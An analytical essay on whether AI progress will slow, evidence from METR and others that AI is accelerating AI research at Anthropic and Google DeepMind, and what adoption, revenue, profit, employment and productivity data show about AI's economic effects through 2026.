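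Revenue can't keep growing at its current rate for long. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue passed $100 billion in July 2026. If it grew eightfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of the American economy. Probably around 2030, expanding compute at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars a year. Progress should slow then unless better methods have made up for slower growth in compute.

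In one of Anthropic's three scenarios for the future, as The Decoder describes them, progress stalls, either because exponential curves turn out to be S-shaped or because of energy and chip bottlenecks. The company thinks this is unlikely because no flattening is visible yet. That is a weak reason, since an S-shaped curve doesn't flatten until it has passed its steepest point, and an electricity shortage needn't show up in test scores before it happens.

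### The limits of reinforcement learning

A more specific argument for a slowdown is that the gains since late 2024 came from expanding reinforcement learning when it used little compute, which companies can't repeat. Suppose a developer spends 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units adds only 9% to total compute. Going from 10 to 100 adds 83%, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget.

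This is why the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The forecast was reasonable, but horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in METR's November update, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster in the second half of 2026 than before. The slowdown could still come in 2027. For now, the forecast's weak point seems to be its assumption that nothing else would improve once reinforcement learning became expensive, since OpenAI's pretraining sped up in the same year that the cheap gains were supposed to run out.

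Individual methods may well yield smaller gains over time, as pretraining at OpenAI apparently did for a while. Overall progress continues if researchers find replacements in time, which they have done so far but may not always do.

### Whether current methods lack something

Some researchers think that no amount of compute will turn today's methods into AGI, because the methods lack something essential. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

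The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came out six months after the first reasoning models and before AI had proved any famous theorem. Its phrase "scaling up current approaches" is also dated, because companies never restricted themselves to larger versions of the same systems. A respondent could have been right about scaling and still have been surprised by AI progress in 2026. Researchers' guesses about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem were wrong by decades, which is another reason not to rely on their opinions here.

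The best-known critics disagree about what current AI systems lack. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to build "world models". He argues that a system that learns mostly by predicting text can't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. He thinks it should instead learn from video and other sensory data, and predict a simplified description of what will happen next, leaving out unpredictable details. The mathematical results of 2026 do little to weaken this argument, because a proof doesn't require knowing how physical objects behave. A general household robot built on a language model would be strong evidence against it.

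Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules and so doesn't make things up. The strongest systems have moved some way in that direction. Agents write and run programs, and mathematicians most trust the 2026 AI proofs that a computer has checked line by line. This lends some support to Marcus's diagnosis but counts against the prediction he made with it, since companies added these tools to language models without giving up on the models.

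François Chollet argues that AI systems lack the ability to learn efficiently, though this has been harder to defend since the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to use neural networks to guide a search for short programs that explain new data, on the theory that a short program learned from a few examples will generalise better than a pattern learned from millions.

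Any of the three could be right about AGI even if progress doesn't slow. Scores in mathematics and programming can keep rising to the maximum even if models can't learn to plan in the physical world. And if an ingredient is missing, someone may still find it; LeCun and Chollet are both looking. Their objections are most useful as forecasts of which abilities will lag, and those forecasts have been fairly accurate. Epoch's staff found that models reuse existing ideas, and METR's staff didn't want to use the evaluations that models designed.

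### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI is now used to develop AI. If better models do more of the research, and that research produces better models, progress could speed up even with the same number of chips.

METR tested this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, in the study behind the AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

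The public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) as they did in the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. Several accounts describe this baseline imprecisely. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra, in an essay on the report, gives the baseline as the previous 12 months. If Anthropic was already speeding up during those 19 months, a comparison with only the last 12 would give a smaller ratio.

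A slow baseline makes later progress look faster. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one way it could be wrong. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

nostalgebraist, who noticed that Anthropic's models sped up about a year after OpenAI's, proposes a simpler explanation. Nobody credited OpenAI's jump to AI agents, which were too weak then to help much, so Anthropic's may just be the same boost from training models to reason, arriving later. This fits the dates well. It has more trouble with OpenAI's pretraining figures, because OpenAI had already had its reasoning boost, and log-perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning anyway. Something new happened at OpenAI in 2026, although its figures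 don't show that AI caused it.

The shape of Anthropic's curve is also in dispute. A larger model can produce a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace, whereas help from AI ought to make the curve steeper for as long as the help continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support a case for a jump at Claude Mythos and no other change. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) But METR also saw scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz thinks these rule out a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. With so few models, we can't use the graph to distinguish this combination from a change of slope alone.

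METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026, and METR says other factors probably played a part in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies don't use compute only for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, so AI would explain 44% of the acceleration (55% of METR's 80%).

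Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the incentive rather than observing it. METR might have helped verify it, but partway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Separating the effect of extra chips from the effect of AI matters for forecasting, even if AI arguably deserves credit for chips that Anthropic assigned only because AI had made its researchers faster. Chips for experiments can run out, and a feedback loop that needs a growing supply of them is weaker than one that doesn't.

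The assessment's biggest problem is that readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't see the reasons for that finding either. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight, but researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

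Anthropic's public statements were more modest than its private ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but most readers would have taken it to mean a lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

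### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would need to get about ten times as much done to double progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The calculation assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute and methods each normally supply 0.5 units of growth, and total growth doubles from 1 unit to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, methods have to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods normally supply two-thirds of the growth, they have to speed up 2.5-fold. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration itself.

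Better methods, in turn, come from labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

progress in methods = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been discovering methods faster for months, so it has used up the easier ones sooner and needs more labour each month just to hold the new pace. This brings the estimate to roughly ten. Cotra pictures researchers living through ten days for every day outside, rather than each having nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

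Every step multiplies the uncertainty in the one before. The table applies the first two steps to several values for the overall speed-up, including 1.7, the part of METR's 1.9 figure that comes from AI.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Labour needed if methods supply 50% of normal growth | Labour needed if methods supply 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.7 times | 5.8 times | 3.5 times |
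| 2 times | 9 times | 5.1 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 12 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore consistent with anything from a doubling of labour to a 25-fold increase. If algorithmic progress has dominated, as Kaplan says, the right-hand column applies, and doubling progress takes about five times the labour. Extra chips for experiments would reduce that further. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute beyond the usual growth, doubling progress would take about 2.5 times the labour.

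Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, but such reports have been wrong before. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Other evidence suggests a large gain but doesn't establish its size. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each adding about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates their productivity. Kwa (2026) put the eightfold figure into standard economic models and estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. That estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute.

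METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a small experiment instead of self-reports. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Four improvements of that size would multiply to more than tenfold. But this was a pilot with one task, and its goal was a number that a computer can measure, which is where AI is strongest. The result may not apply to choosing what to research.

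Cotra's naive projection from the tenfold figure gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration feeds on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds some steps in that feedback loop stronger than others. Better models have clearly produced a lot more research labour. It is less certain that more labour will keep producing more progress, because experiments need compute and some methods may work only in models larger than anyone can yet afford to train. The doubling at Anthropic is good evidence against the strictest version of this worry, that extra labour is useless without extra chips, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but considers it far from inevitable that progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

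Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that companies could track, such as how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute and how much of its research budget goes on computing instead of people. Knowing how companies divide their compute would do much to settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. The paper suggests that governments collect such data confidentially, which would also address Anthropic's objection about helping its rivals.

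### Google DeepMind's steadier numbers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

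AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research very much. If programming takes 30% of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, running experiments, waiting for chips and deciding what to try next still take the other 70%, so research goes at most about 1.4 times as fast. To get Cotra's tenfold gain, AI would have to cut total research time by 90%.

Six weeks later the company's account seemed to change. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much looser meaning than AI that improves itself unaided. AI could well be a major factor in releasing models more often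 even if the index rises no faster than before. Things may also have changed at Google during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu's remarks may have been less carefully worded than the October report.

The October figures are the better evidence because they are measurements and were less flattering to the company that published them. They don't refute METR's figures, since Anthropic may be ahead in using its own agents, and METR's ratio for all developers combined was only 1.4. But they make it risky to treat one company's progress over a year as the pace of the whole industry. If Kavukcuoglu is right about self-improvement, Google's index should soon rise faster than the steady rate Google reported in October.

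## Effects on firms, jobs and output so far

Suppose a ten-person accounting firm starts paying for an AI agent. Official surveys count the firm as a user straight away, even if only one partner ever opens the program. The fee is revenue for the AI developer. If the agent saves no time, the accounting firm's profits fall by the amount of the fee. If it does save time, the firm can take on more clients with the same staff or manage with nine people. Either choice raises productivity, but only the second eliminates a job. Profits rise too, though perhaps only until rival firms buy the same agent and cut their prices, which passes the benefit to clients. Building the data centre that runs the agent added to GDP before the agent did any accounting.

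People on both sides of the argument cite a measure of one economic effect as if it measured another. Neither rising revenue nor flat profits show whether AI has automated anything. Employment and productivity are closer to what the companies promised, but interest rates, trade and many other factors also affect them.

### How many firms and people use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% did from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, which runs to August, about a fifth of the smallest firms use it, compared with more than a third of the largest.

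Firms that use AI are larger on average, so adoption looks higher when measured by employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms had 32% of the employees. Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. In November 2025, about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Some of them presumably use chatbots that their employers don't know about or don't count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of the population using generative AI for any purpose at nearly 53%.

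In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The jump in reported adoption at that date is therefore partly due to the wording. The adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question, and has risen by about three percentage points in roughly half a year under the new one.

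Businesses have become good at predicting their own use of AI, and have a better forecasting record than most AI companies' leaders. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using it within six months, which was almost exactly right.

Adoption figures don't measure how much work has been automated, since a firm that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its call centre over to AI. But they do provide an upper limit, because if four-fifths of firms don't use AI at all, it can't yet be doing much of the work across all firms.

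### What AI developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is about 0.3% of the American economy, although some of the money comes from abroad. The figure is annualised, so it takes revenue over a short period and assumes that customers will keep paying at that rate. Anthropic's October application to list its shares covers revenue already earned. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier.

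The same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of financing instruments. Such losses typically grow when investors value a company more highly, and they don't mean the company spent the money. The remaining $8.3 billion is still a large loss, equal to about half of revenue.

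Gary Marcus had been predicting financial trouble for AI companies since August 2023. He reasoned that because they all used similar methods and data, none could stay ahead for long, and they would have to compete on price. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that this has happened, with lower prices, stronger competition and profits still hard to find. Training is getting more expensive (Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop), and running the models is expensive too. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from a single quarter at Anthropic, which he attributes to a craze for heavy use and to subsidies from Elon Musk.

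The argument about costs is a good one, and the revenue figures weaken it only partly. A generation of models that costs $10 billion would take less than four months of Anthropic's revenue at its average pace in the first half of the year, so the company can afford one. But if competitors catch up within months, it has to keep paying for new generations and may never be able to stop spending and make a profit. Marcus was wrong to expect in 2024 that price wars would keep revenue low. Revenue has multiplied while prices fell, so use must have grown even faster than revenue.

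His evidence from share prices is weaker. When he wrote on 13 November, Nvidia was down 29% over six months, Oracle 35% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%, which he took as a sign that a bubble was popping. He admits he had expected high valuations to collapse much sooner. Nvidia had been financing many of its own customers, and he also argued that it might stop after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang ten days later. A crash could still come, and it would matter for AI progress because AI companies need investors' money for chips. But it wouldn't show that the technology doesn't work, since many useful industries, such as airlines, have been poor investments.

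### Profits at the firms that use AI

If AI were already doing a lot of work cheaply, its customers should be making more money. *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, from the investment firm Apollo, says the technology has delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside tech. In October 2026, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, compared seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins were rising for the seven and flat for the rest, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Slok's earlier figures, in a July article in Fortune (2026), showed the giants' margins rising from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while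 the others' stayed at around 10%.

The giants' gains are little evidence about automation, because several of them sell AI, or the chips and computing it runs on. The flat margins of the other 493 are a real problem for the view that AI is already transforming ordinary business, but the comparison is crude. Slok sorted companies by whether they belong to a group of seven, not by how much they use AI, so an insurer that relies on agents all day is averaged with one that has never bought any. The 493 also include technology companies. And as with the accountants, competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, which would leave margins flat even if AI worked well.

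Slok also says mainstream companies have begun to treat AI spending as a cost to control, while venture-backed start-ups spend more and more. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes his view that most large companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it. If he is right, part of AI developers' revenue comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, and that revenue is weaker evidence that AI pays for itself.

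A Goldman Sachs study, which Fortune (2026) covered in March, also found no meaningful effect on productivity across the economy, but it did find gains of about 30% in two areas. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis compared productivity data with nearly half a million optimistic sentences about AI from what executives tell investors, and found no visible sign of the payoff in the data. Fortune's July article on the comparison (2026) suggests that the payoff could disappear into cheaper and more abundant output. In another survey covered by Fortune, thousands of executives reported no effect on productivity or employment. Executives have every reason to mention large gains, although they may not notice small ones.

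The broadest judgement of this kind comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel, which had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It argued that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but that the benefit doesn't appear in macroeconomic statistics or companies' returns.

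*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's main findings that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development. The panel still seems right that in 2026 AI was "not yet paying its way". Revenue has grown enormously, but $100 billion a year is modest beside the hundreds of billions that technology companies have put into infrastructure, and it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. However, companies build data centres to earn money over several years, so a comparison made during the building will always look bad.

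### Young workers in exposed occupations

The evidence on jobs is more disputed. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), finds job losses among young workers in the occupations more exposed to AI. It uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

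The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between the two groups. If employment started at 100 in both, it ended at 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that in software development, one of the exposed occupations, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

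The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers. Departures from exposed occupations fell, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap can also count one person twice, because a graduate who goes into nursing instead of programming lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed ones. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older group, by as much as 11%.

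Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern and haven't shown that AI caused it, but they did test some rival explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after allowing for each explanation.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
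| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for rising interest rates, probably the most popular alternative explanation, does not change the gap. In a separate reply to that objection, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect employment overall but not that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Accounting for education, however, halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance.

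The interpretation depends on why graduates are struggling. If employers want fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly removes a false signal. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at the written, codified work they learn to do, in which case the adjustment removes the effect it was meant to measure. Two other results favour AI as the explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among jobs that don't require a degree, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. However, exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

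### Why other studies find no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University found little sign that AI had affected the labour market as a whole. Its researchers, writing for Brookings in 2025, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The share of people in the most vulnerable occupations hadn't shrunk, although it should have if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which reprints the findings, notes that this began before AI was in wide use. Exposure to AI had no visible relation to employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports much the same result and likens it to the arrival of computers and, a decade later, the internet.

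The two teams disagree less than their headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of job losses across the economy, which is the first of their six findings. Most of the remaining difference is explained by how few workers were affected. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the employees in the payroll data, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 21-point gap for those young workers in exposed occupations equals 12% of their age group's employment. That is less than 1.2% of total employment, built up over three and a half years, which a study of the whole labour force could easily miss.

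The payroll study's data also extend almost a year beyond those in Yale's test, which end around August 2025. The payroll records are detailed enough to follow one age group in one set of occupations, while the usual national surveys are too small to do this well. But the records come only from customers of one payroll company, ADP, and overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The pattern is weaker in national surveys, so 19% may overstate the gap for the country as a whole.

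Exposure also rates what AI could do in an occupation, and employers can respond to that potential before using any AI. If a manager freezes graduate hiring after hearing an AI executive's forecast, fewer graduates are hired in an exposed occupation even though AI isn't doing the work. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) tracks exposure and actual use separately for this reason. Some evidence suggests that anticipation matters. About a third of organisations in a survey cited in the *AI Index Report 2026* expected AI to shrink their workforce over the coming year, and in nearly all lines of work the expected cuts were larger than those already made.

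Using data on actual AI use, Goldman Sachs economists saw clearer signs by October 2026 of an effect outside the technology sector. Among American industries other than manufacturing, those where more firms use AI have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Both relationships are statistically significant, but industries that were already trying to cut staff may have been quicker to buy AI.

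The gap among young workers hasn't grown any faster as the models improved. It was 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and 19% in June 2026, after another 11, so its average growth slowed from just under half a point a month to just over a third of a point. Between those dates, agents went from novelties to useful programming tools. If AI is the cause of the gap, its effect on hiring has not so far tracked the models' capability.

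### Productivity and the investment boom

The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, or 0.1% over the year. Output per worker must therefore have risen by about 2%, which some officials saw as the start of an AI boom. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, calls the evidence for that thin. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the rise to firms letting go of extra workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Such layoffs raise output per worker without any new technology.

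Total factor productivity, which measures output per combined unit of labour and capital, is a better guide to technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco produces a version that also corrects for how hard firms work their staff and machines. Slok reported in October 2026 that this version showed no lift from AI. So economists who have looked at the American figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly attribute little or none of the growth to AI so far. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for the US Congress, added a productivity gain from AI to its projections in February 2026, but that is an assumption about the future.

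These statistics would capture little of the benefit that people get from free chatbots, because GDP counts what people pay. The *AI Index Report 2026* puts the value of AI to consumers at $172 billion. Such estimates depend on what people say a free service is worth to them, so this figure is better treated as a rough guess than as an amount missing from GDP.

GDP does count the building of AI, and this is where most claims that AI is driving the American economy come from. Apricitas, a newsletter on economic data, put spending on data-centre construction at an annual pace of more than $42 billion, over four times the level when ChatGPT was launched. That is for the buildings, and the chips inside them cost far more. The AI100 panel says this investment is propping up parts of the economy. It would do so even if nobody ever switched the computers on, since an idle data centre adds as much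 to GDP during its construction as a busy one. (Chips that America imports add nothing, because GDP counts only domestic production.)

The boost to growth also depends on investment continuing to rise. If spending on AI rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth. If it stays at 2% the next year, it adds almost nothing to growth, even though just as many data centres are being built. This is why Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, can expect the boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 even though he says AI investment is still rising rapidly.

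Rising AI share prices have also increased consumer spending, because people spend more when they feel richer. Goldman estimates that this added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of consumer spending over the past year, equivalent to 0.25% of GDP. That would be about a ninth of GDP growth at the 2025 pace, and it came from share prices rather than from the use of AI. The effect can reverse if the shares keep falling. Hatzius still expects AI to raise productivity and profits eventually, partly through disruption to jobs that would hurt the economy at first.

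### How large an effect would show up

Finding no effect of AI on productivity growth means little if the data couldn't have shown one. In a typical year, growth is perhaps one percentage point above or below its average for reasons unrelated to technology. Averaging over three years reduces this variation to about 0.6 points. AI would then have to add about 1.6 points a year to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result at the usual level. Over three years, that would raise output per hour by about 5%, which is what the economy would gain if AI took over nearly 5% of all paid work.

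The same reasoning gives rough thresholds for the other figures. For profits, the calculation assumes that a third of large companies use AI and that an analyst would notice a rise in the average margin from 10% to 11%. For young workers, it uses the margins of error in the payroll study.

| Statistic | Effect needed for a good chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| Productivity, over three years | AI does nearly 5% of all paid work |
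| Average profit margin | Users cut their total costs by more than 3%, after paying for AI, and keep all the savings |
| Jobs of exposed workers aged 22 to 25, no adjustments | A gap of 10 points |
| The same, allowing for education, interest rates and working from home | A gap of 16 points |

These thresholds are high relative to how much people were using AI. By the end of 2025, people were using AI to help with about 5.7% of work tasks. Even if AI had halved the time for every one of those tasks, output per hour would have risen by less than 3%, or about one point a year. The productivity statistics for those years therefore can't show whether AI makes people twice as fast whenever they use it or makes no difference. The fully adjusted estimate for young workers ranges from a loss of 19 points to a gain of three, so it doesn't show whether AI harms them either.

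The statistics are much better at ruling out large effects. If AI had taken over a tenth of all work in three years, output per hour would be up by 11%, which is too much for any plausible amount of noise to hide. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030. A loss of that size would be several times the smallest loss the payroll data can detect, and it would be obvious well before 2030.

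## Why economic effects may trail capability

In the same year that AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, about four in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they didn't use it. One possible explanation is that firms haven't yet reorganised around the technology. AI may also save money on too few tasks to matter, speed up only some of the steps in a job, or be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Or the gains may already exist but not show up in the statistics. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different forecasts. A better model could fix unreliability almost at once, but would do little for a firm that needs five years to reorganise.

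### Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors

The economist Paul David described the standard precedent for this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which gained them little. The big gains came in the 1920s, as owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. Waiting was often sensible, because the old buildings still worked and a new layout usually required a new building.

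*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how reorganising work around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit a year. Ten of them spend a year retraining colleagues and redesigning the work, so output falls to 90. The firm has built something valuable, but the statistics show only a 10% drop in productivity. The next year everyone returns to normal work and output reaches 110. Measured productivity rises 22%, although the firm produces only 10% more than it did at the start. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a J. The three economists estimated that counting this hidden investment in computers and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% above the official figure.

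In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same history to AI. They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the wider changes in organisations and laws. They expect transformative effects to take decades because each stage can only move so fast. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that this forecast doesn't depend on capability stalling, and that disappointment over GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them. It also warns that "deployment is not diffusion". For example, nearly a year after ChatGPT got its first reasoning models, less than 1% of its users were using one on any given day.

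Ethan Mollick's *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) supports this explanation with accounts from executives at companies that adopted AI aggressively. They keep telling Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the companies as a whole haven't had a boom. The small teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people, and then are held up by the legal, marketing and sales departments. If these accounts are accurate, access to the technology can't be the main obstacle, because colleagues in the same company have it too. However, the accounts are anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured a hundredfold gain.

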